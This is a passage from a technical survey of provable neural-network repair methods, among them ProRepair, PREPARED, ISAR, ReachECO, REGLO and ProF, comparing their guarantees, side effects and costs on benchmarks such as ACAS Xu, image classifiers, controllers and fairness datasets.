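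The repair moves the features towards the centre of the box, although aiming for the nearest side would seem to need less change. As the features approached the side, their distance from it and the gradient of that distance would both shrink towards zero, so training might stall just outside the box. The distance to the centre is still at least r when the features reach the side. Ma and colleagues also compared the box search with a gradient search for one good set of features. Both preserved accuracy, but the box search corrected more faulty inputs that the repair had not used. They attribute this partly to the margin around the centre, since the features of a similar input may land slightly off target and still be inside the box.

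### From points to regions by bisection

To repair a region, ProRepair runs the point repair inside a counterexample loop. In each round, it uses a verifier, auto-LiRPA, to bound the network's outputs on the region above and below by linear functions of the input. If the lower bounds never go below zero, the rule holds throughout the region. Otherwise, ProRepair takes the input where they are lowest as a possible counterexample and runs the network on it. It repairs the network on the inputs that actually break the rule, then verifies every region again.

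The verifier's bounds are loose on a large region, so a possible counterexample may not be a real violation. Suppose the rule for the original two-neuron network is y ≤ 1.2 on [0.5, 1.5], which the network meets because its output peaks at 1. Using only the bound h2 ≥ 0, the verifier gets y ≤ x, which allows an output of 1.5 at x = 1.5, where the real output is 0.5.

ProRepair deals with this by halving each region that hasn't passed. In the example, a cut at x = 1 leaves h2 inactive on the left piece and active on the right, so the bounds become exact and both pieces pass. With several inputs, ProRepair cuts along the one with the highest product of width and estimated effect on the output, much as PatchPro does. On ACAS Xu, this rule repaired all 36 networks in an average of 4.4 seconds, while always cutting along the widest input repaired 34 and took 7.5 seconds.

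ProRepair is sound because it returns a network only when proofs cover every piece of the input region. The proofs come from a verifier and don't rely on fixed activation patterns, so the boundaries between the network's linear regions may lie anywhere in the input region. The method also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh and GeLU, which have no linear regions.

### ProRepair on ACAS Xu

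Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks they tried, while APRNN repaired eight. ProRepair took 0.9 to 21 seconds per network, and APRNN's successful repairs took 20 to 26 seconds each. ProRepair ended with 22 to 445 pieces of the input set, whereas APRNN started with at least 500. ProRepair also called a complete verifier whenever the number of pieces had doubled, because auto-LiRPA can't settle some of the harder cases.

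This test uses a stronger version of property 2. The original requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Ma and colleagues require it to have the best score, so that the network always gives that advisory in this situation. The result is therefore not directly comparable with SpecRepair's 28 repairs out of 36, because almost all of those tasks used the weaker version. The stronger version suits ProRepair, whose requirements must all hold together, whereas the original is met if any one of the four other advisories scores worse.

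It also requires the same advisory across the whole region, although Katz and colleagues had reported that even the worst score for "clear of conflict" is acceptable there. A network that passes the new test may therefore no longer give advice that the designers wanted. Ma and colleagues did not measure side effects on these networks because the original training and test data are not public, but SpecRepair's evaluation had done so without that data.

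### Point repairs compared with earlier provable methods

Ma and colleagues also retested three earlier methods on lists of points. For each of 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, they repaired a digit classifier with six hidden layers using 100 corrupted images at a time. They then measured the repaired network's accuracy on other images with the same corruption, whereas "generalization" in this literature usually means the gain in accuracy.

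| Method | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on unused corrupted digits | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 seconds |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 seconds |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5 seconds |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 seconds |

REASSURE corrected almost nothing beyond the listed images, as in Fu and Li's own digit experiment. Ma and colleagues liken it to a lookup table. The average combines very different results for different kinds of corruption. For fog, accuracy on unused images rose from 23.2% to 81.9% with ProRepair, 56.2% with APRNN and 30.0% with PRDNN, but many of the other corruptions had caused few errors before repair.

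The differences were larger for backdoors. Each repair used 50 images that contained an attacker's trigger and required the correct label for each. In one case that Ma and colleagues examined closely, APRNN lowered accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points and ProRepair by 1.5. Plots of the features showed that APRNN's accuracy fell because the classifier no longer separated the classes, even though the features were unchanged. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images for three of the 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. The Blend attack mixes a faint random pattern into the image, and BadNets adds a white square.

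| Network, images and attack | Before | ProRepair | APRNN | PRDNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, traffic signs, Blend | 98.5% | 97.2% | 58.5% | 62.0% |
| VGG11, traffic signs, Blend | 97.6% | 96.7% | 5.4% | 8.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, BadNets | 93.6% | 90.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

In the last row, both older methods preserved accuracy better than ProRepair, but they corrected 30.2% and 36.6% of the unused images with a trigger, compared with 89.8% for ProRepair. Across all 24 combinations, ProRepair lost just under two points of accuracy on average and about five at most. It took at most 2.3 seconds, while APRNN took between two minutes and half an hour and PRDNN took up to six hours.

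ProRepair's developers ran these comparisons, and memory limits weakened the older methods. On the large image networks, APRNN and PRDNN could change only a few hundred rows of one layer's weights, because a linear program for the full layer would not fit in memory. They might do less damage with more memory, but their high memory use results from how they work.

### When ProRepair returns no network

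ProRepair can fail in three ways. The search may find no safe box within its limit on moves. Training may not give every listed input an allowed output, for example because two inputs have similar features but need different labels. In region repair, the number of pieces may exceed 10,000. A repair may still exist in any of these cases, so the method is sound but not complete.

Verification is the main obstacle to repairing high-dimensional regions. On CIFAR-10, ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts with 40 varying pixels, 48 with 100, and 41 with 160. Ma and colleagues then replaced auto-LiRPA with a cruder verifier that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Successes fell to 11 with 100 varying pixels and to none with 160, so better verifiers should allow ProRepair to repair regions with more varying pixels.

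They also let all 784 pixels of a digit vary and repaired 49 of 50 cases, but each pixel could change by only 0.001, whereas SpecRepair's digit experiments allowed 0.03. Their analysis shows that the running time per round grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, and doesn't depend on the number of corners. But they treat the number of pieces as a constant, and the number of cuts needed for a difficult region may rise steeply with the dimension.

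Nothing in the training objective protects other inputs either, since it measures only the distance between the features of the faulty inputs and their targets. The evidence that accuracy losses are small is experimental, whereas REASSURE's locality is proved.

### Parametric linear relaxation

A year before ProRepair, *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) showed how to keep the linear program without listing the region's corners. Its tool, PREPARED, calculates a lower and an upper bound for every neuron over the whole region, as a verifier does. Since the weights are not known in advance, as they are in a verifier, PREPARED treats the bounds as unknowns alongside the new parameters and links them with linear conditions.

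The difficult term is the product of an unknown weight w and an input x that may lie anywhere between two known limits, say 1 and 2. For any given w, the largest possible value of w·x is either w or 2w, depending on the sign of w. An upper bound u is therefore valid exactly when it meets two linear conditions:

> u ≥ w and u ≥ 2w

If an input between 1 and 2 is multiplied by a weight w, a lower bound on the product must be at most w and at most 2w. These two conditions cover every input in that range and every possible weight. For a ReLU, an upper bound on the output must be at least zero and at least the upper bound on the incoming value. The lower bound is harder because it only has to satisfy one of two inequalities. PREPARED instead sets it to a fixed fraction, between 0 and 1, of the lower bound on the incoming value.

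From the next layer onwards, the bounds on the incoming values are also unknowns, so a free weight would multiply another unknown. PREPARED therefore changes only the biases in those layers, the same restriction that APRNN places on each of its programs. The final conditions require the output bounds to lie in the allowed set. Each weight adds a few conditions, so the program grows with the size of the network, not the number of corners. Tao and Thakur prove that a solver can find the optimum in polynomial time and that any solution meets the specification.

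The drawback is that the bounds on different neurons are calculated without accounting for their shared input. In the two-neuron network with x in [1, 2], h1 lies between 1 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1. If only the output layer may change, the calculated lower bound on the output combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2, which gives 1 − 2·1 = −1. This is below the true minimum of 0 because no input produces both values, since h1 is lowest at x = 1 and h2 is highest at x = 2.

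The program therefore has to raise the bound by 1.4 to reach 0.4. The largest change to any parameter is then at best 0.467, compared with 0.1 when the program uses the corners.

| x | Original output | Program with corners | Program with bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.87 |

Both repairs are correct, but the second changes the network far more than necessary. The optimum of a relaxed program is the smallest change that can be certified using the bounds, which may be much larger than the smallest change that works. Even if the relaxed program has no solution, a repair may still exist. Listing corners is clearly better in one dimension but impossible in 784.

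### PREPARED on benchmarks, photographs and text

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and properties from the 2022 verification competition VNN-COMP. They knew of no efficient tool for the same problem, so they built baselines by adding a verifier to existing methods and repeating each repair until the result passed verification.

| Task | PREPARED | DL2 with a verifier | APRNN with a verifier |
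| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One broken property, 423 cases | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| All of a network's properties together, 66 cases | 62 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED needed at most 45 seconds per property. The competition provides no data for measuring accuracy, so these figures don't measure how much the repairs changed the networks' other outputs.

Accuracy figures are available for two image classifiers, one with 17.2 million parameters and one, for TinyImageNet photographs, with 51.9 million. Each had to correctly classify 50 foggy photographs and every image that differs from one of them only slightly in each pixel. In the table, SABR is a training method designed to produce robust networks that are easy to verify.

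| Method | CIFAR-10: regions repaired, of 50 | Accuracy (79.2% before) | TinyImageNet: regions repaired, of 50 | Accuracy (28.9% before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.3% | 50 | 28.2% |
| DL2 with a verifier | 50 | 73.6% | 47 | 22.8% |
| SABR with a verifier | 50 | 57.1% | 50 | 20.2% |
| APRNN | 5 | 79.0% | 12 | 28.8% |

PREPARED took 88 seconds on the smaller network and 11 minutes on the larger. SABR was faster and corrected more of the related foggy images not used in the repair (192 of 200 on TinyImageNet, compared with PREPARED's 149), but it lost much more accuracy on ordinary photographs. However, repair with PREPARED lowered the share of TinyImageNet test images for which a verifier could prove robustness from 20.5% to 16.8%.

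The other large model was a 12-layer BERT, a language model used here to classify the sentiment of film reviews. A verifier could prove robustness for 60 of 66 sentences before the repair and for all 66 afterwards, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%. After repair with APRNN or DL2, the verifier still couldn't prove robustness for some of these sentences. The experiment shows that the method works on a transformer, but only six sentences needed repair, and the permitted disturbance was 0.0001. PREPARED handles networks of this size by changing only the last few layers, so the linear program doesn't have to cover the rest.

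In a further experiment, Tao and Thakur trained a network to imitate a simulation of flowing rock in the Earth's mantle, then used PREPARED to impose conservation of mass on all weighted averages of the training inputs. On the test data, the network violated conservation by about 10⁻¹², as little as the simulation itself. Ordinary training left a violation some ten million times larger, although its overall predictions were slightly better, with a prediction error of 0.26% against 0.50% for PREPARED.

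Ma and colleagues compare ProRepair with APRNN, PRDNN and REASSURE, which they regard as the only provable methods that scale to medium-sized networks, but not with PREPARED. The "best existing method" in their ACAS Xu claim, with eight repairs, is APRNN. ProRepair and PREPARED both easily beat APRNN on regions, but these experiments don't establish which of the two is better.

Tao and Thakur also state that the earlier APRNN paper showed REASSURE, an older method, to be unsound and incomplete, which contradicts Fu and Li's theorems. An engineer who relies on a REASSURE patch would do well to run a verifier on the patched network.

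The follow-up, *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), places requirements on a network's gradients, which measure how its outputs respond to small changes in the input. Its tool, ProGrad, changes the network's parameters so that the gradients provably meet given constraints. In a control system, a constraint might require that a braking command never weaken as an obstacle gets closer. Gradients are also used to explain which parts of an input led to a prediction, and the experiments constrained these explanations for ResNet image classifiers and the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

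## How are controllers and fairness properties repaired?

Engineers repair controllers by scoring whole runs of the machine, and they repair fairness properties by limiting how much outputs can differ between similar inputs. Both kinds of requirement involve more than one input and output. A controller's actions change its later inputs, so an action may cause a failure many steps later. A fairness rule compares the outputs for two people, and either output might be acceptable on its own. In both cases, an engineer can usually recognise a failure without knowing the correct output.

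### Scoring a whole trajectory

A trajectory is the sequence of states that a system passes through from a starting state. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on trajectories, with operators such as "always" and "eventually" that apply over a stated period. Its robustness score is negative if a trajectory fails a requirement and zero or more if it meets it, and the size of the score is the margin. "Always" and "and" take the lowest score, while "eventually" and "or" take the highest, much as in SpecRepair's satisfaction function.

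Suppose the two-neuron network controls a cart at position x, and each step moves the cart by half the network's output. The task is to reach 1.8 within two steps without passing 2. The score is the smaller of M − 1.8 and 2 − M, where M is the highest position the cart reaches. From x = 1, the original network moves the cart to 1.5 and then 1.75, so the score is −0.05. Lengthening either move could complete the task, so neither move is wrong by itself.

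Raising the output weight on h1 to 1.2, as in the solver's repair, corrects this run but spoils another.

| Output weight on h1 | Positions from x = 1 | Score | Positions from x = 1.5 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (original) | 1.5, 1.75 | −0.05 | 1.75, 1.875 | 0.075 |
| 1.2 | 1.6, 1.96 | 0.04 | 1.9, 2.14 | −0.14 |
| 1.08 | 1.54, 1.83 | 0.03 | 1.81, 1.98 | 0.02 |

Only a weight between about 1.05 and 1.10 works for both starting positions. With thousands of starting positions, there may be no controller that succeeds from all of them.

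### Demonstrations, rewards and shields

If a safe controller exists, the network can learn from it. Lu and colleagues describe two methods that use demonstrations from model predictive control, which uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead. The first method adjusts one layer to match the demonstrated actions while keeping the outputs within a safe range. It solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as 0 or 1 for a neuron that is off or on. Engineers have used this method on a controller for a prosthetic limb, where the safe range prevents drastic movements. The second method, minimally deviating repair, retrains every layer while keeping the parameters close to their old values.

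Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning can use the robustness score as its reward. But the score depends on the whole history, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes the current state contains everything relevant. STLGym solves this by storing past states during training. F-MDP instead adds flags to the current state, such as whether a car has built up enough momentum, but an engineer has to design them by hand.

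A shield leaves the network unchanged. Before each action the network proposes, the shield calculates whether a fallback controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If not, the fallback takes over. The shield needs a reliable model of the machine, and the network is still faulty when used without the shield.

### ISAR: repairing some starting states without breaking others

None of these methods guarantees that runs that succeeded before the repair will still succeed after it. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) makes this its main requirement. It defines "repair with preservation" as repairing as many failing starting states as possible while ensuring that every starting state a verifier has already proved safe stays safe. The original controller meets the second condition, so a solution always exists, though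 it may repair nothing.

Their method, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), works as follows:

1. Divide the possible starting states into small regions and run a verifier on each. Protect every region that passes.
2. Simulate the controller from 100 random starting states in each region. A region with at least one failing run needs repair.
3. Choose the failing region with the highest average score, since it is probably the easiest to repair.
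4. Try up to 100 small random changes to the parameters, keeping only those that pass two tests.
5. Simulate the remaining failing regions again. Protect any that no longer have a failing run, and return to step 3.
6. When progress stops, run the verifier on every region again.

The first test in step 4 uses a quantity called the energy, which the search tries to raise:

> energy = average score of the failing runs + λ · average of log(score) over the protected runs

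The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls without limit as a protected score approaches zero. The first test uses simulated annealing: a change that raises the energy passes, and one that lowers it by Δ passes with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls by 5% after each attempt. The search therefore accepts some setbacks early on, which helps it escape dead ends, and becomes stricter later. The second test rejects any change that gives any protected run a negative score.

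In the cart example, x = 1 needs repair and x = 1.5 needs protection. With λ = 0.01, changing the weight to 1.08 raises the energy from −0.08 to −0.01. With λ = 1, the same change lowers it from −2.6 to −3.8, because the barrier outweighs the repair. A weight of 1.2 fails the second test for any λ.

ISAR doesn't run the verifier inside the loop, because verifying one region took six minutes on average in one benchmark and 33 minutes in the other. It therefore relies on simulated runs to protect regions during the search. A protected region could still fail the final verification, although this didn't happen in the experiments.

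### What ISAR repaired

The first benchmark is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The second is the mountain car, whose engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so it has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum and then reach the top within 110 time steps. Both controllers are small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons respectively.

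ISAR repaired 730 of 896 failing regions (81.4%) for the underwater vehicle and 123 of 523 (23.5%) for the mountain car. In both benchmarks, it preserved every region that was already verified. The table shows the number of regions of each kind. The abstract of the later journal article lists the two benchmarks in one order and their percentages in the other.

| Benchmark | Controller | Verified | Not verified, but no failure found | Failure found |
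| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwater vehicle | Original | 141 | 963 | 896 |
| Underwater vehicle | ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 |
| Underwater vehicle | ISAR without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 |
| Mountain car | Original | 366 | 11 | 523 |
| Mountain car | ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 |
| Mountain car | ISAR without protection | 485 | 52 | 363 |

"Repaired" here means that 100 simulated runs succeeded, which is much weaker than a proof. After the repair, the verifier could prove safety for 469 of the mountain car's 900 regions but only 173 of the underwater vehicle's 2,000, even though the vehicle had the higher repair rate. The verifier is conservative, so many of the vehicle's other regions may well be safe.

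ISAR doesn't protect regions that had neither passed verification nor shown a failure before repair. Mountain car had eleven such regions. ISAR repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 failed afterward, so about ten of the eleven evidently began to fail.

Protection made little difference to the number of repairs for the underwater vehicle, but it reduced the number for the mountain car from 189 regions to 123. Without protection, the search for the car also broke 29 verified regions. Protection raised the running time from 27 seconds to 26 minutes for the vehicle and from 15 seconds to 6 minutes for the car, because every attempt simulates all the protected runs. When Lu and colleagues replaced simulated annealing with gradient ascent, they found no acceptable change in either benchmark.

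In the journal article, Lu and colleagues compare ISAR with the other approaches. On the underwater vehicle, the best version of STLGym repaired 81.3% of the failing regions, almost as many as ISAR, but some verified regions no longer passed. Those regions were the farthest from the failures, and the new training had used only starting states taken from the failures. Both imitation methods kept every verified region passing but repaired fewer failing ones.

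On the mountain car, STLGym with one learning algorithm repaired 23.9% of the failing regions, slightly more than ISAR, but it lost 89.1% of the verified regions. F-MDP repaired 27.3% of the failing regions. The imitation methods repaired less than 7% and lost about 90% of the verified regions. The model predictive controller they imitated succeeded from only 2 of 8,173 failing starting states, so their results reflect the quality of the demonstrator as much as the quality of imitation.

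The shield did poorly for a similar reason, its reliance on long-range predictions of complicated motion. It spoiled 4.9% of the successful runs for the vehicle and wrongly intervened in 41.8% for the car. Lu and colleagues state that it rescued 26.6% of the vehicle's failing runs, but the count they give, 471, is only 5.3% of the 8,910 failing runs they tested. A shield with a better fallback controller could perform quite differently.

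### Searching backwards for the action to change

ISAR changes parameters at random because a failed run doesn't show which action caused the failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) finds such actions by searching backwards from the failure. In its example, a car approaching a slower one may still be at a safe distance but moving too fast to avoid a collision by braking, so the repair has to change an earlier action.

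The repair method ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and use one fixed action in each. For each step, it calculates a set that contains every state the machine could reach. If part of that set leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO searches for a different action with a safe continuation. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches for a continuation that is one step longer. A solver then combines all the required changes, because two failures may require different actions in the same cell. The repair adds a correction in the affected cells and leaves the controller unchanged elsewhere.

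This gives a stronger guarantee than ISAR's. A returned controller is safe on every trajectory from the chosen starting set, either up to a time limit or, if the set of reachable states stops growing, forever. Kresse and colleagues also prove that the method terminates. If it tries every available action and the solver doesn't run out of time, it finds a repair whenever its approximate model of the motion can certify one.

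ReachECO repaired all five cruise controllers in an average of 19 seconds when given only the collision states. It took 2 seconds when also given the states that made a collision unavoidable. Kresse and colleagues also trained cruise controllers with STLGym for another 200,000 steps, but none became safe in every simulated run. In a separate navigation task, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier couldn't certify it. Changing 39 cells was enough for certification, although some of those changes may correct failures that exist only in the approximate model.

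All three test systems have few dimensions, and the search takes a lot of computation when a repair must account for many future steps. The method also can't repair an ordinary ReLU controller, whose output varies continuously within each linear region.

### Requirements on pairs of inputs

Individual fairness requires that people who differ only in sensitive attributes, such as age or gender, receive similar outputs. A counterexample is a pair of inputs that breaks this rule, such as two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's age but receive different decisions. Finding one requires no labels, because the rule only compares the network's outputs with each other. However, a network that gives everyone the same output also satisfies the rule.

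"Similar outputs" can mean close scores or the same decision, and neither implies the other. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score zero or more. Scores of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but lead to different decisions. Scores of 0.1 and 5 both lead to approval, although they are far apart. REGLO limits the difference in scores, while ProF requires the same decision.

### REGLO: steep regions reveal violations

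*REGLO*, by Fu, Wang and colleagues, repairs networks for global robustness, which means that any allowed change to any input in a region shifts the output by at most ε. Individual fairness is the special case in which only sensitive attributes may change.

REGLO uses the network's gradient to avoid searching over pairs of inputs. If two inputs at most d apart have outputs that differ by more than ε, the output must change at a rate above ε/d somewhere between them. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so REGLO can test a whole region by checking one point.

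For the two-neuron network, suppose inputs within 0.5 of each other must have outputs within 0.4. The critical slope is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The tent has slopes of 1 and −1, so both regions are suspect. The pair 0 and 0.5 breaks the rule, because the outputs differ by 0.5. But a steep slope doesn't prove that a particular pair is a counterexample. For example, the inputs 0.75 and 1.25 have the same output because they lie on opposite sides of the peak, at equal distances from it.

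REGLO repairs a network in four stages:

1. A mixed-integer program finds the linear region with the steepest gradient. REGLO records the region, excludes it and repeats the search until no remaining region is too steep.
2. A verifier runs two linked copies of the network, one for each input of a pair, and bounds how far the values in the last hidden layer can differ.
3. A robust convex program finds the smallest change to the output weights that keeps the output difference within ε for every difference allowed by those bounds. "Robust" means that the condition must hold for a whole set of values, and "convex" means that any local optimum is also the best solution overall.
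4. Because the new weights may make other regions too steep, REGLO searches again and repairs the old and new regions together.

Changing only the output weights doesn't move the borders between linear regions. In the two-neuron network, the slopes are w1 on the left and w1 + w2 on the right, and the smallest repair changes the weights from 1 and −2 to 0.8 and −1.6. Every pair now meets the rule, but the whole tent shrinks by a fifth, lowering the peak output from 1 to 0.8.

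For piecewise-linear networks, Fu and colleagues prove that REGLO always finds a repair that meets the property on the whole input region. A repair always exists because all the output weights can be set to zero. The network then gives the same output for every input, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful network. The full guarantee also requires an exhaustive search for steep regions. For larger networks, REGLO uses random sampling instead, and the guarantee is weaker.

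The experiments include both cases. On three security datasets with 7 to 25 input features, the networks repaired by REGLO satisfied their properties and had accuracies from 93.1% to 98.6%. The repairs took between 3 seconds and 9 minutes. VGRP, a method that trains robust classifiers from the start, took more than two hours on two of the datasets and hadn't succeeded on the third after 24 hours. Its accuracy was slightly lower than REGLO's on all three.

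For the German Credit dataset, Fu and colleagues required that changing an applicant's age alter the score by at most 0.01. They repaired 30 randomly chosen areas instead of searching exhaustively.

| | Before repair | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest difference found by an attack | 1.31 | 0.028 |
| Upper bound proved by the verifier | 12.5 | 0.29 |
| Sampled pairs that break the rule | 75.5% | 0.0% |
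| Accuracy | 76.6% | 75.6% |

This is a large improvement with little downside, but the network still doesn't satisfy the property. The attack found a pair whose scores differ by 0.028, nearly three times the limit, so the 0.0% must be rounded.

When the rule applied only to applicants aged 25 to 54, accuracy fell to 69.3%, although Fu and colleagues describe the loss as less than 0.9%. Labeling every applicant a good risk would be about as accurate, since 700 of the dataset's 1,000 applicants are good credit risks. On a classifier of traffic signs, the proved bound for one class fell from 232.3 to 7.6, still above the limit of 0.5. The largest difference found was 0.2, which is within the limit, so it is unclear whether the repaired network satisfies the rule.

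### ProF: the same decision for a whole neighbourhood

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method that repairs a network's fairness for a list of people. The network must make the same decision for each person on the list and anyone who differs from them only in the sensitive attributes. An engineer can also extend this requirement to people who differ slightly in another attribute, such as by one working hour per week.

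Suppose the two-neuron network approves a loan when its output is at least 0.4, and x is a sensitive attribute between 1 and 2. The network approves applicants up to x = 1.6 and refuses the rest. Raising the output bias by 0.4 approves everyone, while lowering it by just over 0.6 refuses everyone. Both repairs are fair. A method that minimises the change raises the bias and so approves all applicants, whether or not they can repay.

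ProF has two steps. The first trains all the layers before the last to produce similar features for everyone in a group. A verifier bounds the features over the group, and gradient descent narrows those bounds. A second term in the loss preserves accuracy on 100 to 500 labelled training examples. Training alone can leave some groups with inconsistent decisions, so the second step solves a mixed-integer program for the smallest change to the last layer that makes decisions consistent within every group. A binary variable for each group selects the decision everyone in it receives.

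The second step needs tight bounds for the same reason PREPARED does. With separate bounds on h1 and h2, the smallest bias change ProF could certify in the loan example is 1.4. ProF instead bounds each feature by linear functions of the input, which preserves the connection between the features and reduces the change to 0.4. With these bounds, the repair problem would normally contain products of unknown weights and unknown features. ProF removes them with linear programming duality, which replaces the search for the worst features with an equivalent search over new variables that the weights don't multiply.

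Ma and colleagues prove that any solution gives consistent decisions throughout every listed group. A solution always exists here too, because the program can set all the weights in the last layer to zero.

The tests of ProF used four datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with 100 people in each repair list. The table shows averages over nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. GRFT, an earlier method, trains the network to reduce the differences between its outputs for known discriminatory pairs.

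| People or inputs with inconsistent decisions | Before | ProF | GRFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the repair list | 9.22% | 0% | 2.78% |
| In the full dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% | 3.02% |
| Among 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | 1.31% |

Only the zero in the first row is proven; the other reductions, 95.93% on the full datasets and 93.16% on random inputs, are measurements. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.27 percentage points with ProF and 3.32 with GRFT. When the rule covered two sensitive attributes together, ProF still repaired every listed group, but 1.85% of people in the full datasets continued to receive inconsistent decisions.

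On the German Credit dataset, ProF's networks made no inconsistent decisions anywhere after repair for gender or age, and their accuracy was 69.67% in both cases. These results need careful interpretation, because a network that classifies every applicant as a good risk would produce much the same figures.

After ProF's repair, tools that actively search for discrimination found more of the remaining discrimination than random sampling did. Across all the datasets, four such tools found 84% to 95% fewer cases than before the repair. But in the income dataset, one tool still found 74% as many cases of racial discrimination as in the original network, although ProF had provably removed it for all 100 people in the repair list.

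## How do the methods compare in guarantees, side effects and cost?

No repair method leads in guarantees, side effects and cost together, although published comparison tables can suggest otherwise. Fu and Li rate five approaches on seven guarantees, and only their own method, REASSURE, gets a "yes" for all seven. Ma and colleagues rate ten methods on six attributes, and only their own, ProRepair, gets top marks on all six. The criteria differ between the tables, as Fu and Li include completeness and locality, which ProRepair lacks, while Ma and colleagues include an unchanged architecture and support for smooth activation functions, which REASSURE lacks.

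### Guarantees in one table

The table below compares the main methods for requirements on single inputs. The "Minimal" column shows the quantity that a method provably minimizes. "Data" means examples beyond the failures or the rule.

| Method | Repairs | Sound | Complete | Minimal | Local | Ends | Architecture | Activation functions | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
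| SpecRepair | Regions | Yes | No | No | No | Not proved | Kept | Any its verifier supports | Optional |
| Veritex | Regions | Yes | No | No | No | At a round limit | Kept | ReLU | Optional |
| Cohen and Strichman | Regions | Yes | For the freed weights | No | No | In principle | Kept | ReLU | Optional |
| Minimal modification | Points | Yes | For one layer | Weights of that layer | No | Yes | Kept | ReLU | None |
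| Arachne, CARE | Points | No | No | No | No | At a search limit | Kept | ReLU and smooth | Labelled examples |
| PRDNN | Points; regions of one or two dimensions | Yes | For one layer | Parameters of that layer | No | Yes | Changed | Any for points, piecewise linear for regions | None |
| REASSURE | Points and regions | Yes | Yes | Outputs, among repairs linear on the region | Yes, if γ is large enough | Yes | Changed | ReLU | None |
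| Self-correcting layer | All inputs | Yes, for ordering rules | Unless rules conflict | No, but keeps an allowed first choice | Yes | Yes | Changed | Any | None |
| APRNN | Points and regions | Yes | No | Parameters and outputs together, in each linear program | No | Yes | Kept | With straight parts | None |
| ProRepair | Points and regions | Yes | No | No | No | At set limits | Kept | Any its verifier supports | None |
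| PREPARED | Regions | Yes | No | Change that its bounds can certify | No | Yes | Kept | ReLU, at least | None |

The entries for REASSURE follow Fu and Li's theorems, which Tao and Thakur dispute. A theorem can also cover more kinds of network than the software does. For example, Ma and colleagues note that PRDNN's implementation supports only ReLU.

### Complete for which changes?

PRDNN and minimal modification are complete for changes to one layer. Fu and Li rate both as incomplete because their definition requires a method to find a repair whenever one exists, and some networks can be repaired only by changing more than one layer.

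The methods differ in what an engineer can learn from a failed attempt. If PRDNN fails, the engineer knows to try another layer. If APRNN fails, Tao and colleagues claim only that it could not repair the network with the given settings, such as how the user grouped the layers, so other settings might work. If ProRepair fails, a repair may also still exist.

### The smallest change to what?

In the two-neuron network, the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to its effect. Every repair in the table below meets the specification y ≥ 0.4 on [1, 2]. The last column gives the largest change in output for any input between 0 and 2.

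| Repair | Largest parameter change | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Largest output change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Output bias raised to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradient training of the output layer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Solver, one free weight (w1 = 1.2) | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Minimal modification of the input weights | 0.067 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
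| Weight chosen by NNrepair's score (w2 = −1.6) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| nRepair, h2 held constant above 1.5 | – | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| PRDNN, weight into h2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1, then a jump to 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| REASSURE, patch 0.4(x − 1) | – | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear program over corners, output layer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ProRepair, hidden layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
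| PREPARED's bounds, output layer | 0.467 | 0.47 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

Seven repairs reach the lowest possible output change, 0.4, with parameter changes ranging from 0.067 to 0.4. ProRepair makes the smallest parameter changes in the table but changes the outputs slightly more than those seven. Changing w2 by 0.4 is one of the largest parameter changes, yet it leaves every output up to x = 1 unchanged.

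That change to w2 produces the same function as REASSURE's patch because h2 becomes active at x = 1, where the faulty region begins. In a larger network, the effect of changing a single weight will rarely line up with the border of a faulty region, and REASSURE has to build the border itself.

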